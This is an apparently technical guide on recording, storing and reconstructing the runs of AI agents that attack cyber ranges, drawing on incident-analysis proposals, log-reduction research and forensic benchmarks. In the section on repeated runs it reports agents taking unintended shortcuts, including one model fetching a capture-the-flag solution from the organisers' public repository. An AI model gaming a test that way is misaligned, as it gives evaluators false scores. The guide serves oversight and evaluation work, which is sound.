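*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that, in case an agent causes harm, developers store by default all inputs and outputs of the model and of the other parts of the system, including the reasoning and the results of tool calls. Each entry should have a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the component. Developers should also keep system documentation, a changelog for every model version, and details of how the agent used its tools, such as where it got its credentials, what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before, during and after use.

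Public incident reports would contain only a redacted part of this, and investigators would get the rest on request. In serious cases, investigators should also get access to the same model version in the same software environment so they can re-create the incident. Ezell and colleagues focus on what developers hold and don't mention packet captures or host audit logs, so an evaluator of attack runs has to add these.

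METR published its own proposal on 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Decoder's summary, an investigation should first establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. It should also find out whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several instances of a model worked together, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then look for causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the planned countermeasures would work.

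Together, these proposals suggest a minimum list for attack runs:

| What to keep | What investigators need it for |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts of all agents, with the reasoning where available, and the scaffold's own logs | To follow the agent's reasoning and look for deception |
| Exact versions and settings of the model, prompts and scaffold, plus continued access to that model | To repeat the run and test what the agent would do in other circumstances |
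| Packet captures with decryption keys, and host events from every machine | To check the agent's account and find actions it didn't report |
| Run identifiers, the credentials planted in each run, and any files or messages that agents left for each other | To tell agents apart and find out whether they worked together |
| The permitted scope, active safeguards, detection rules and alerts | To establish what the agent was allowed to do and which defences worked |
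| Machine images, and snapshots from the end of the run | To rebuild the environment and examine evidence that no recorder collected |
| Loss counters, clock offsets, checksums and the results of the planted-event test | To judge how far to trust everything else |
| A timeline of staff decisions and the names of those involved | To know whom to interview and when people intervened |

Investigators can't answer METR's questions about training from these records. They need the developer's training data and records of its training runs, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't have.

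Storage costs partly determine how long to keep records, but the usual limits for customer data are too short. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest that developers use a similar default period, extend it if an investigation becomes necessary, and plan longer storage from the outset where incidents are more likely. Attack runs qualify for longer storage. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a developer with a 30-day limit could delete the evidence before investigators finish. An evaluator who uses a model through a developer's service should keep a separate transcript, because the developer may delete its copy while it is still needed, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default.

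## What storage costs and how the volume is cut

How long an evaluator can afford to keep a full record depends mostly on the packets, which take up far more space than the logs and transcripts. The calculation is the same for every kind of record:

volume = average rate × duration × number of runs

Recording a link that carries 1 gigabit per second (125 MB per second) fills 10.8 TB of disk a day. Few ranges are that busy. A range that averages 40 megabits per second (5 MB per second) over a 20-hour run produces 360 GB of packets, and ten such runs produce 3.6 TB. The 40 megabits per second is an assumption, which the range's owner can replace with a measurement from a trial run. The measurement should cover every recording point, because a packet that crosses two mirrored virtual switches may be stored twice.

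Published rates for host events vary widely. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) cites about 1 GB a day for a workstation and 3 to 33 GB for a web server. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports only 1.3 GB in a week for the web server of a small research laboratory. For a range without heavy customer traffic, 1 GB per machine per day is a reasonable estimate. Twenty machines, about the average size of the company networks in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, would produce 17 GB in 20 hours. If five of them were web servers at the top rate of 33 GB a day, the total would be 150 GB.

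Transcripts are tiny in comparison. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, or about 0.3 GB at an assumed four bytes per token. Storing each message only once may take much less space, since token counts often count the earlier conversation again each time the model rereads it.

The snapshots from the end of a run are much larger. Assuming each machine has 8 GB of memory and the run changed 2 GB of its disk, 20 machines add 200 GB.

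The last column of the table uses an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for online storage. Providers' prices differ, but the costs scale in proportion to the price.

| Record | Basis | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs, cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 40 megabits per second (assumed) | 360 GB | 3,600 GB | 72 dollars |
| Host events | 20 machines (assumed) at 1 GB a day | 17 GB | 167 GB | 3 dollars |
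| Transcripts | 73.1 million tokens at 4 bytes (assumed) | 0.3 GB | 3 GB | 6 cents |
| Snapshots | 10 GB per machine (assumed) | 200 GB | 2,000 GB | 40 dollars |
| Total | | 577 GB | 5,770 GB | 115 dollars |

Storing an evaluation with 122 runs, the number AISI reviewed after its July 2026 incident, would cost about 1,400 dollars a month if every run were this large. Storage cost alone is therefore seldom a good reason to discard evidence before anyone has analysed it.

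### Why companies have to discard more

Most methods for reducing logs and packets come from large organisations, which have a much harder storage problem. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a bank with 200,000 machines would need about 17 petabytes to keep host events for half a year at 0.5 GB per machine per day. A full year at 1 GB per machine per day would take about 70 petabytes and cost 1.4 million dollars a month at the price assumed above.

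Companies need such long records because they don't know when an attack began. Xu and colleagues cite 188 days as the average time advanced attackers stayed hidden in 2014. An evaluator knows when the agent started and stopped, and has perhaps 20 machines to record for less than a day.

Privacy is also a smaller problem for a range than for a company. A company has a reason to delete its packets early because they contain employees' messages and customers' data, while the customer records in a range are usually invented. If an agent gets out of the range, however, the captures may contain real people's data, and the evaluator has to restrict access to them.

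One disadvantage of a range is that evaluators repeat the same task many times, for every new model and often for several settings of each, so even small runs add up. But repetition also makes some data redundant. All runs can start from the same machine images, so the evaluator can store each image once and then save only the parts of the disk that changed.

### The cost of searching

Without an index, a program has to read the entire record to answer each question. At an assumed 500 MB per second, reading one run's packets takes 12 minutes, and reading ten runs' packets takes two hours. This is acceptable for a handful of questions but not for the hundreds that come up in a reconstruction.

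An index makes searching faster, but it takes up space and somebody has to run the database. Xu and colleagues found that 100 computers produced more than 200 million events a day. Processing them required a mid-range to high-end server and databases of over 200 GB. That is more than 2 GB per machine, at least twice the size of the raw audit data (0.5 to 1 GB per machine).

Tracing an intrusion can be slow, because each step leads to more events that the database has to look up. Michael and colleagues cite a case in which a simple backward trace could take days. Hossain and colleagues cite a test in which graph databases couldn't find the shortest paths in a graph with 128 million edges, even on a computer with 256 GB of memory.

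For packets, the evaluator can avoid most of this cost by running Zeek over the capture once and indexing only the resulting protocol logs. An analyst can search those logs for the right connection and then extract its packets from the capture file. For host events, the reduction methods below are useful mainly because they make searching faster, since storing the raw logs of ten runs costs only about $3 a month.

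### Keeping only the start of each connection

A few long connections usually carry most of the data on a network. *Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel* (Maier, Sommer and colleagues, 2008) describes a recorder that exploits this, called the *Time Machine*. It stores only the first part of each connection, typically 10 to 20 KB.

At three large research networks, 91 to 94 percent of all connections were shorter than 10 KB, so the recorder would have kept them whole. But more than half of all connections had no contents. Of the connections with contents, a 10 KB limit would have cut short 14 to 19 percent.

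In live use at two of the networks, a limit of 15 KB left less than 6 percent of the traffic to store. In one two-week period at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the Time Machine reduced 22.7 TB to 0.6 TB. It also gave the laboratory's staff evidence that their older recordings lacked. Those recordings left out ten services, including all web traffic, because the laboratory couldn't store all 1.5 TB of its daily traffic.

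The method discards the later data in every long connection. When a computer at the laboratory downloaded a trojan, the staff recovered only the first 15 KB of the program. In the earlier invented example, the recorder would keep less than 1 percent of the 2.1 MB customer archive, so an analyst could not compute its hash to prove which file the agent took. The recorder still keeps the packets that open and close a TCP connection, and their sequence numbers usually show how much data passed.

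Zeek's *time machine* page claims that the cutoff doesn't impair analysis unless it is too low, because most of the interesting data is in the first few packets. This is often true of web requests, but an agent may work in a single SSH session for hours. Even the short "mwebb" session transferred 358 kB, and a 15 KB cutoff would keep about 4 percent of it. The recorder would discard most of the commands, and logged encryption keys can't recover data that was never stored.

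An attacker can also exploit the limit by sending harmless data first. To reduce this risk, Maier and colleagues let an intrusion detection system lift the limit for suspicious connections and addresses. In two weeks, it lifted the limit for 427 connections and 592 addresses, and set a 50 KB limit for 12,532 addresses that were scanning the network. But the recorder can't recover data it has already discarded, and the limit still applies to an agent that triggers no alert.

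It is safer for a range owner to record everything and shorten the connections after the reconstruction has identified the machines the agent used. The owner knows the agent's starting machine in advance and could exempt it from the limit, but the agent may later work from servers it has taken over, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. The laboratory had to discard data as it arrived, but the owner of a range that produces 360 GB per run can keep all of it until those machines are identified.

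### Replacing packets with flow records

Maier and colleagues' figures also give a rough estimate of how much storage flow records save. The Berkeley laboratory logged 218 million connections in two weeks, with traffic of 1 to 2 TB a day. At 1.5 TB a day, the average connection carried about 96 KB. If we assume a flow record takes 100 bytes, the records would be about 0.1 percent of the size of the traffic.

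At the University of California, Berkeley, where connections were shorter, the same calculation gives about 0.6 percent. A 360 GB run would therefore shrink to between 0.4 and 2 GB.

Flow records save much less space for scans. The scan of 1,000 ports in the earlier example took about 2,000 small packets, or roughly 150 kB in a pcap file, while its 1,000 flow records would take 100 kB. Replacing those packets with flow records would lose the header details to save only about 50 kB, and replacing the web exploit's packets would lose the exploit itself.

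### Merging host events

Programs often repeat the same operation. An archiving program may read a large file in hundreds of blocks, each of which can produce an event. Xu and colleagues merge two events of the same type between the same source and target if two conditions hold:

- Between the two events, the source received nothing new from elsewhere.
- Between the two events, the target passed nothing on to anything else.

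A merged event has a time range that covers both original events. Suppose tar reads customers.csv at times 5 and 7. The two reads can't be merged if a backup job changes the file at time 6, because only the second read could have picked up the change. They also can't be merged if tar writes to the archive at time 6, because what tar read at time 7 can't have influenced that write.

Xu and colleagues tested this method on more than 10 billion events that 31 machines produced in a month, and it reduced the data by 56 percent on average. They also tried two more aggressive methods. One merges bursts of activity around a single busy process even when the conditions above don't hold, which raised the reduction to 70 percent. The other drops certain system files and any temporary file that only one process used, which raised it to 77 percent.

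To measure the errors, the researchers ran backward traces from 20,000 randomly chosen events. Merging under the two conditions added no false links to any trace. Merging bursts added false links to 45 traces, and merging all similar events within ten seconds added them to 2,778, or 14 percent. The savings also depended on the software. On Linux, merging under the two conditions removed 70 percent of web browsers' events but only 21 percent of databases'.

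A merged log doesn't show how often something happened or exactly when. If a background program reads the same file 400 times over an hour, the log may contain a single hour-long event. An evaluator should therefore match events to tool calls, and do any counting needed to measure noisiness, before merging the events.

### Preserving only the results of a trace

Xu and colleagues' conditions are so strict that none of the events in the archiving example can be merged. The program alternately reads file A and writes file B, so a write follows every read. But if A hasn't changed between reads, the later reads bring in nothing new. Hossain and colleagues merge such events by checking what each file and process already depends on, not just its latest neighbours.

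The method has two versions. *Full dependence* preserves the results of backward and forward traces. *Source dependence* preserves only the results of the most common investigation, in which an analyst traces backwards to find the original entry points and then forwards from them. For each process and file, this version keeps a list of every original source that could have influenced it, and it drops any event that wouldn't add a source to the target's list.

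On logs from five machines, full dependence reduced the number of events by a factor of 7 on average, and source dependence by a factor of 9.2. Xu and colleagues' safe method, which Hossain and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, achieved only 1.8. The files on disk became 35 times smaller with full dependence and 41 times smaller with source dependence, but a factor of 8 came from a more compact format that replaces repeated names with numbers.

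Both versions merge only reads, writes and code loads, which typically make up over 95 percent of events. Program starts, deletions, renames and permission changes stay in the log. Like Xu and colleagues' method, both versions replace exact times with ranges.

Source dependence can also remove steps that matter when the attacker is an agent. Suppose an agent comes in through one connection and starts two scripts, and the second reads a file where the first wrote its findings. If the scripts and the file all depend on the same sources, the read adds nothing to the second script's list of sources, so the method drops it. A trace would still find the right entry point, but the log would not show that one script used the other's findings. Full dependence would keep that read, so it is the better choice for reconstructing an attack run.

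The smaller graph is especially useful for searching. With full dependence, Hossain and colleagues fitted the graphs for all five machines, 103 million events in total, into 260 MB of memory. At the same ratio, 500 million events would need about 1.3 GB, so an analyst could trace an entire attack run on a laptop without a database server.

### How much attack evidence survives

Xu, Hossain and their colleagues tested their methods partly on attacks they had selected themselves. Michael and colleagues carried out the first independent comparison, using six attack scenarios. They found that existing methods made logs up to 93.7 percent smaller but kept as little as 7.3 percent of the evidence related to the attacker.

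This is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' proof that their methods preserve the results of traces. Michael and colleagues counted the relevant events that remained in the log, and a trace can still reach the right file even if most of the events along the way have been removed. But an evaluator who wants to know what the agent did at every step needs those events. Xu and colleagues' safe method kept every event that represented a new flow of information, but produced larger logs.

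Michael and colleagues also propose their own method, LogApprox. It learns which files each program normally uses and removes only file accesses that match these patterns. File accesses made up 89 percent of the events in their data. In their tests, LogApprox kept all events that identified the attack and saved about as much space as earlier methods. It could work well in a range, where the evaluator can record normal activity by running the machines without the agent.

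At the volumes assumed here, however, an evaluator has little reason to apply any of these methods to the only copy of the host logs. It is better to store the raw logs and make a reduced copy for analysis, so that the analyst can go back to the original if the reduced copy lacks an important step.

### Compression and cheaper storage

Ordinary lossless compression works well on logs and transcripts because they repeat the same names and phrases. Encrypted traffic hardly shrinks because it looks random. In a range that encrypts its internal traffic, compression therefore does little to reduce the captured traffic, which is the largest part of the record.

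Compressed data can also be slower to search if a program has to unpack it first. *SEAL* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to compress host logs that avoids this. In the paper's tests, 89 percent of queries ran faster on the compressed data than on the original, and the results were identical.

Moving older data to slower storage also saves money. The Time Machine does this on a small scale by keeping new packets in memory, moving them to disk when the memory is full, and deleting the oldest when the disk is full. At the Berkeley laboratory, 150 MB of memory held about seven minutes of traffic on average, and 500 GB of disk held up to 15 days. Searching memory for a connection took 0.2 seconds on average, while searching both memory and disk for all of a machine's recent traffic took 26 seconds.

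A fixed disk limit is risky for evaluators because one busy run can push out the records of an earlier one. Expiry dates are more predictable. If the number of runs is steady, the amount of stored data levels off at

stored volume = volume produced per month × months kept

At ten runs a month, keeping everything for six months means storing about 35 TB, which costs about 690 dollars a month. If nothing were deleted, the total would reach 346 TB after five years and cost about 6,900 dollars a month. Assuming archive storage costs a tenth as much, archiving all 346 TB would cost about 690 dollars a month. Archives often charge for retrieval and can take hours to return a file, so they suit data that evaluators rarely need.

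The time needed to investigate and publish results is a good basis for deciding how long a range keeps its full record. METR estimates that an investigation can take months, so six months is a sensible minimum. Companies' retention periods are a poor guide because they often reflect limited storage. The Time Machine kept about four days of packets at a university network in Munich because its disk had no room for more, and Michael and colleagues note that companies often delete host logs within days for similar reasons.

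### Publishing results without the raw data

Telemetry can be too large to publish even when storing it costs little. Chen and colleagues, who recorded agents with five host recorders at once, won't release their raw telemetry (system-call captures, provenance graphs and long event streams) because of its size. Once a venue accepts their paper, they plan to publish their code, the list of runs, each detector's result for every run, copies of the agents' memory and settings files, and checksums.

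With these files, an outsider could check the paper's arithmetic. For example, the paper reports that Falco, a monitor that applies fixed rules to system calls, flagged 43 of 55 attacks and 21 of 60 harmless test runs. An outsider could count the individual results to confirm both totals, and could also check that no run appeared in both the training and test data.

But nobody outside the team could confirm that Falco gave those results on the original recordings. The released files also don't show whether the software that combined the five recorders' output lost or misread an event. Other researchers couldn't test a new detector on the system calls, though such testing is often the main reason to want someone else's data.

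The checksums only let someone who later obtains a raw file confirm that it is the one the researchers used, so they don't fill this gap. Chen and colleagues mention that others could instead repeat the experiment, which requires isolated machines, recorders with administrator rights and access to a model. Repeating it can test the overall finding but can't verify the original runs, because the agents would act differently.

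Evaluators could make checksums more useful by combining them with spot checks. They would first publish the checksums of all runs, then let an outsider choose a few at random and receive the raw data for those. If a share f of the runs contains errors and the outsider checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one faulty run is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 10 percent of the runs are faulty, checking 20 runs gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one faulty run. Twenty runs of the size assumed above come to 11.5 TB, which is too much for a normal download but fits on a few disks. The outsider also needs the skill to recognise an error in the raw data.

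### What to keep and when to delete it

How long to keep data in full should depend mainly on whether the range could produce it again. An evaluator can regenerate background traffic at any time, but an agent will probably never take exactly the same steps twice, and its developer may withdraw the model. Evaluators should therefore keep complete records of the agent's actions the longest, and can reduce the background data once the reconstruction is finished.

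| Record | For at least six months | Afterwards | When to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, raw host events, settings and checksums | Everything | Everything, compressed in archive storage | When nobody relies on the results any more |
| Packets to and from machines the agent used, with decryption keys | Everything | Everything, in archive storage | After about two years, if protocol logs and extracted files remain |
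| All other packets | Everything | Flow records and the first 15 KB of each connection | Together with the agent's packets, except for the flow records |
| Snapshots | Everything | Only those of machines the agent changed | After about one year |

The six months are a minimum. The evaluator shouldn't reduce any data until someone has finished the reconstruction and checked it against the raw data, and an open investigation or a dispute about the result should stop all deletion. Assuming the machines that the agent used account for a tenth of the traffic, their packets take up 36 GB per run. The shortened connections add about 19 GB if the Time Machine's 6 percent applies, so the packets take up about 55 GB in total instead of 360 GB.

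When there are hundreds of similar runs, the evaluator can keep complete packets for only some of them. These should include every run in which the agent succeeded for the first time, broke a rule or did something nobody can explain, plus a random sample of the others. An archive of only unusual runs would mislead later researchers about how the agents normally behaved.

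## Rebuilding the intrusion path

A finished reconstruction lists the agent's actions in order, with the machine, account and result of each, and shows how one action made another possible. The analyst starts from packets, audit events and a transcript, and most of these records concern things the agent had no part in. The work takes seven steps:

1. Convert all records to one format and one clock.
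2. Set aside the range's background activity.
3. Group the remaining events into actions.
4. Put the actions in order.
5. Link each action to the earlier ones that made it possible.
6. Label each action with a technique.
7. Mark each action as attempted, succeeded or unknown.

### From events to actions

The common format can use the fields needed for host events, plus a pointer to the original record. The analyst corrects each timestamp by the measured clock offset but keeps the original in case the correction is wrong.

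Timestamps alone are often not enough to find the log lines that record an attack. When Anand and colleagues looked up the attacks in DARPA's OpTC recordings, the documented times were often off by seconds, so they had to search the surrounding lines for file names, process numbers and addresses.

Attack events are also rare, making up fewer than 7 in every 10,000 log records in APTInvestBench. An evaluator can filter out most of the unrelated records by comparing the run with a recording of the same range without the agent. But an event that looks like background may still be part of the attack, for example if the agent changed a script that the nightly backup runs. It is safest to filter out an event only if it matches the background recording and no path in the provenance graph leads to it from the agent's processes.

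A single command can produce hundreds of events, so the analyst needs a rule for where one action ends and the next begins. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks, treats each decision or operation by the attacker as one step in its Linux cases. The system calls, packets and log lines it causes are evidence for that step. A new command, target or purpose normally starts a new step, while repeated attempts against the same target count as one. An evaluator who also wants to measure noisiness should store the number of attempts with the step.

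Wang and colleagues merge records from different sensors if they describe the same event, and keep them separate if they have an independent actor, object, time or effect. Two events on the same machine can be separate actions even if they happen a second apart.

Counting each tool call as one action is simpler but misleading. One call may run a script that scans ten machines and logs in to three, and five calls may retry the same login. The evaluator should decide what counts as one action before comparing runs, because that choice affects the number of steps.

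Some actions on different machines happen too close together for their timestamps to show which came first. If each clock is accurate to within 0.02 seconds, this applies to any two timestamps less than 0.04 seconds apart. The analyst should treat the order as unknown unless one action needed the result of the other.

To find which actions caused others, the analyst traces them through the provenance graph and searches the transcript for reused values. Order alone doesn't establish cause, because an agent may scan a database server and then find a password on the web server without the scan having helped. Most links in DiagChain's reference answers record only that one step followed another, so Liu and colleagues caution that their ordering score measures chronological order rather than causation.

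Most analysts take the labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (goals, such as moving to another machine) and techniques (ways of achieving them, such as logging in over SSH). With these labels, an analyst can compare runs that used different commands for the same purpose.

Labels also lose detail. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) labelled agents' steps in capture-the-flag challenges using ATT&CK and several other catalogues. The most common label in the exploitation phase, applied to 40 percent of the steps, was writing and running a script to solve the challenge. That label doesn't show which flaw the script exploited, so the analyst has to record the flaw separately.

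### Telling a success from an attempt

What the agent sent proves only that it attempted an action. To prove that the action succeeded, the analyst needs an effect that a failed attempt would not have caused, and should look for it first in the target's records.

| Action | Evidence of an attempt | Evidence of success | Not enough to show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | A connection to the login service | A session under that account, in which a command runs | A long encrypted connection |
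| Exploit against a server | A request that contains the exploit | The server process starts a shell or writes a file it normally wouldn't | A reply with the code for "OK" |
| Gaining administrator rights | The start of an exploit program | A later process in the same tree that runs as administrator | A message from the program that it worked |
| Data theft | A process reads the file and opens a connection | The receiver confirms all the bytes, or holds a file with the same hash | The creation of an archive |
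| Securing lasting access | A new entry in the job scheduler | The job runs and contacts the agent | The entry alone |

The amount of traffic is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. *CFA-Bench* (De Santis, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of forensic skill, includes recordings of 20 attacks on 13 kinds of service, of which 15 succeeded and 5 failed. A failed attack on GitLab, a platform for managing code, produced 9,978 packets, while a successful one against an older version produced 6,680. For SaltStack, a program for administering servers, the failed attack produced 29 packets and the successful one 32. A vulnerable version does not prove that an attack worked either, since one of two attacks on the same vulnerable version of Airflow, a scheduling program, failed.

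Proving that an action took place often requires more than one record. For example, a log line about a new file may give only the number of the process that created it, so the analyst needs a second line to learn which program had that number. In APTInvestBench, 70.1 percent of the actions provable from the full logs required at least two records, and 63.4 percent could be proved with more than one combination of records.

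Wang and colleagues therefore define, for every action q, a collection B(q) of record combinations that would prove it. A set of records S proves the action if

B ⊆ S for at least one combination B in B(q)

A range owner could write such a list for each expected step before the first run. A trial run would then show whether the recorders collect enough data to prove that each step happened.

If the records show an attempt but no result, the analyst should mark the action as "unknown", because the recorder may have lost the evidence of success. The analyst should mark it as "attempted" only if there is evidence that it failed, such as a rejected login.

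### When the records disagree

In a hypothetical run, an agent at 10.0.5.20 has to steal customer files from the file server at 10.0.8.11. The range owner has logged the encryption keys for web traffic but not for SSH.

| Step | Transcript | Packets | Host events | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan of the web server | Three open ports | 1,000 connection attempts, three accepted | A scanner starts on the agent's machine | Succeeded |
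| 2. Exploit of the reports form | The name of the web server's user account | The request and the same reply | The web server process starts a shell | Succeeded |
| 3. Search for passwords | A backup script with the password for "mwebb" | The script's text in a reply | The shell's child process reads the script | Succeeded |
| 4. Login to the database server as "mwebb" | "Permission denied" | A short SSH connection | A failed login | Attempted |
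| 5. Login to the file server as "mwebb" | A prompt from the file server | A long SSH connection | A successful login and the start of a shell | Succeeded |
| 6. Upload of the customer archive to the agent's machine | No output within 30 seconds; the model writes that the upload failed | 0.9 MB of the 2.1 MB archive | A program on the agent's machine writes 2.1 MB to a file | Disputed |

The upload in step 6 succeeded, although two of the three records suggest that it failed. To determine this, the analyst should work out what each record would contain if the upload had succeeded and what it would contain if it had failed, rather than accept what most of the records suggest.

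The transcript would be the same in both cases, because the scaffold stopped waiting after 30 seconds and the model inferred the failure from the missing output. The transcript therefore contains no evidence of what happened after the timeout.

The capture could be incomplete because the connection broke or because the recorder missed packets. We can tell which happened because a TCP receiver regularly confirms how many bytes have arrived without a gap. The last confirmation in the capture covers the whole archive, and the connection then closes normally, so the recorder must have missed the missing 1.2 MB. The switch's count of discarded packets also rose during those seconds, which fits this explanation.

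The host event points to success, but the agent has administrator rights on the machine that logged it and could have faked the entry. Comparing files is a stronger check. The file server's snapshot still contains the archive, and the archive's hash matches that of the file on the agent's machine. The agent couldn't have produced a matching file without obtaining the archive's contents.

Step 6 therefore succeeded even though the model reported a failure, so a score based on its final report would have been wrong. Without the confirmations and the snapshots, the analyst would have had to mark the step as unknown. The reconstruction should include this reasoning next to the result so that others can check it.

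### Comparing the paths of repeated runs

An evaluator needs to reconstruct several runs to know which path through the range is typical. *Bounty Hunter* (2025) describes an automated attack program that repeated a scenario 1,000 times in each of two set-ups. Its paths differed in the number, order and variants of their actions, even when the configuration was unchanged. An AI agent's choices can also vary from run to run.

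Suppose the designers of the range expected an agent to scan the web server, exploit the form, find the password, log in to the file server and upload the archive. Three runs reach the goal:

| Run | Path |
|---|---|
| A | Scan, exploit the form, find the password, log in, upload |
| B | Scan, guess passwords on the database server, scan again, exploit the form, find the password, log in, upload |
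| C | Scan, open a shared folder that needs no password, upload |

Only the scan and the upload appear in all three runs, so these are the only steps a defender could have expected to see every time. The password guessing in run B was a *dead end*, because no later step used anything from it. A backward trace from the upload helps find dead ends, since it leaves out actions that did not contribute to the upload through files or processes. The analyst also has to search the transcript, because the agent may have learned something useful from a failed attempt.

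The second scan in run B is *backtracking*, a return to an earlier phase of the attack. Milner and colleagues measure this with the share of phase changes that move forward:

m = forward phase changes / all phase changes

For example, an agent may go from gathering information to analysing a weakness, return to gathering information, and then move through analysis and exploitation to the phase after the break-in. Four of its five phase changes are forward, so m is 0.8. In the study, runs with a demonstrated exploit averaged 0.80, while runs that took a shortcut averaged 0.50. The shape of the path depended more on the type of challenge than on the model, so m can't be used to rank models across different ranges.

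Run C used a route that the designers hadn't intended. Such routes are common in capture-the-flag challenges. Milner and colleagues reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges, in which the agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It attacked the target | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which a person confirmed | 10.9% |
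| Neither | 16.2% |

In the last group, the flag was usually exposed somewhere (151 cases). The model recalled the flag or looked it up in only 17 cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and found the solution with the flag in it. Counting only flags backed by an executed attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percent.

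These shortcuts were hard to find without reconstructing the path. A keyword search of the command that first produced each flag marked 29.0 percent of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2 percent of the earned ones. Checking one run per challenge isn't enough either, because 40.3 percent of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved had both earned and unsupported flags.

Other studies suggest further points of comparison. *AEGIS* (2026) compares attack paths generated by language models with human-written ones by the number of machines compromised, the phases covered, the mix of techniques and the attacker's behaviour after the break-in. *RangeFactory* (2026) collected five runs on each of 1,148 ranges, one with a guide to the attack and four without, and used milestones to locate where the runs diverged. It kept failed runs if their logs were complete, which is good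 practice because an archive of only successful runs would hide most dead ends. But the agents received different amounts of information in the four unguided runs, so not all of the differences between those runs are due to chance.

### How well language models do this work

Language models can search logs much faster than people, and some answer specific questions about them well. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) gave models packet captures and logs from 17 scenarios and asked 129 questions about them. Claude Sonnet 4 found, on average, 94 percent of the expected evidence. The scenarios come from public training exercises, some with published solutions, so the models may have seen the answers in their training data.

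Older models did much worse. CFA-Bench includes packet captures and service logs, but De Santis and colleagues gave their GPT-4o agents only a packet reader and web search. Each agent had to decide whether the attack had succeeded, which service it had targeted, whether that service was vulnerable, and which known flaw the attacker had used. The best agent named the right service in 42.3 percent of cases and the right flaw in 14.3 percent.

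Three agent designs scored 13.3, 23.5 and 17.3 percent on determining whether the attack had succeeded, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 75 percent. The scores are low partly because some agents ran out of room for text and gave no answer, which counted as wrong. The scores also nearly match the average number of work cycles in the same table (13.3, 23.3 and 17.3), so one of the two rows may be a mistake.

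Models have improved since then. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) asked them 229 questions about 25 incidents and found that newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, did significantly better than earlier ones, especially on complex tasks. It also reports that they still have a lot of room for improvement.

False alarms are a more persistent problem. In June 2026, Anand and colleagues published AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios with host logs from Linux and Windows. AuditBench tested five models from 2025 on four tasks: judging whether an alert was real, and finding signs of lasting access, movement to another machine, and data theft. In the alert task on the OpTC data, all five recognised every real attack, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 portions of harmless logs as attacks, while GPT-5 flagged 12.

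Data theft was the easiest to find, and movement between machines was the hardest. The best model found 7 of 19 such movements in the OpTC data and raised 30 false alarms. Larger models weren't always better. Llama 4 Maverick did better with a compact list of relations between processes, files and connections than with raw logs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs on every task. An evaluator should therefore test both formats with the model they plan to use.

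Many false alarms came from the names of files and programs. In 18 of the 19 mistakes shared by at least four of the five models, the models' explanations relied heavily on a name, such as that of a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Relying on names is a particular risk in a range, where designers may give machines and files names that hint at their purpose.

Building a complete path is harder than finding single events. DiagChain has 69 cases with 849 steps in total. A model completes a step only if it finds the evidence, uses it and puts the step in the right place. The best of six model configurations completed 39.6 percent. Smaller models often found evidence and then left it out of their answers, while larger ones used more of it but made mistakes in the order of the steps. This suggests that an analyst who uses a large model should check that order first.

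### Deciding what to collect

Wang and colleagues tested how missing records affect an investigation. To build APTInvestBench, they turned published attack reports into 56 simulated intrusions and used software to generate 16.4 million log records of attacks and normal activity. They then removed some records in different ways to create 370 cases under seven conditions. The main study used ten of the intrusions.

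| Condition | What the investigator can search | Actions the records can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint only | Host records, including connections that the hosts logged | 85.3% |
| Network only | Network records | 37.3% |
| Short retention | 8 hours of host records, 6 of network and application records, 4 of records from the network's edge | 65.3% |
| Sampling | All host records and about half of the groups of network events | 94.7% |
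| Targeted removal | Everything except the proof of one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Harmless removal | Everything except an equal number of background records | 97.3% |

By subtraction, only host records could prove 60 percent of the actions, only network records could prove 12 percent, and either kind could prove another 25 percent. If a range owner can keep only one kind, it should be host records, but this would make about one action in eight impossible to prove. Keeping both kinds for only a few hours was worse than having no network records. The owner should therefore make sure the records cover the whole run before adding more sensors.

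The models often missed proof that was in the records. Each model received three leads, only one of which came from the attack, and had to cite specific records for every action it reported. Across all conditions, the eleven models found sufficient evidence for 44.3 percent of the provable actions but cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0 percent. With full records, GPT-6 Astra found proof of 80.3 percent, the highest share of any model.

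The share of supported actions was only 1.6 percentage points lower with endpoint-only records than with full records, but many of the supported actions were different. Out of 100 actions that both sets of records could prove, reports based on the full records supported 27.5 on average. Reports based on the endpoint records missed about 10 of those 27.5 (35.5 percent) and supported about 8 others.

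An evaluator deciding whether to drop a telemetry source should list the actions that matter and check whether each one can still be proven without that source, rather than rely on total coverage.

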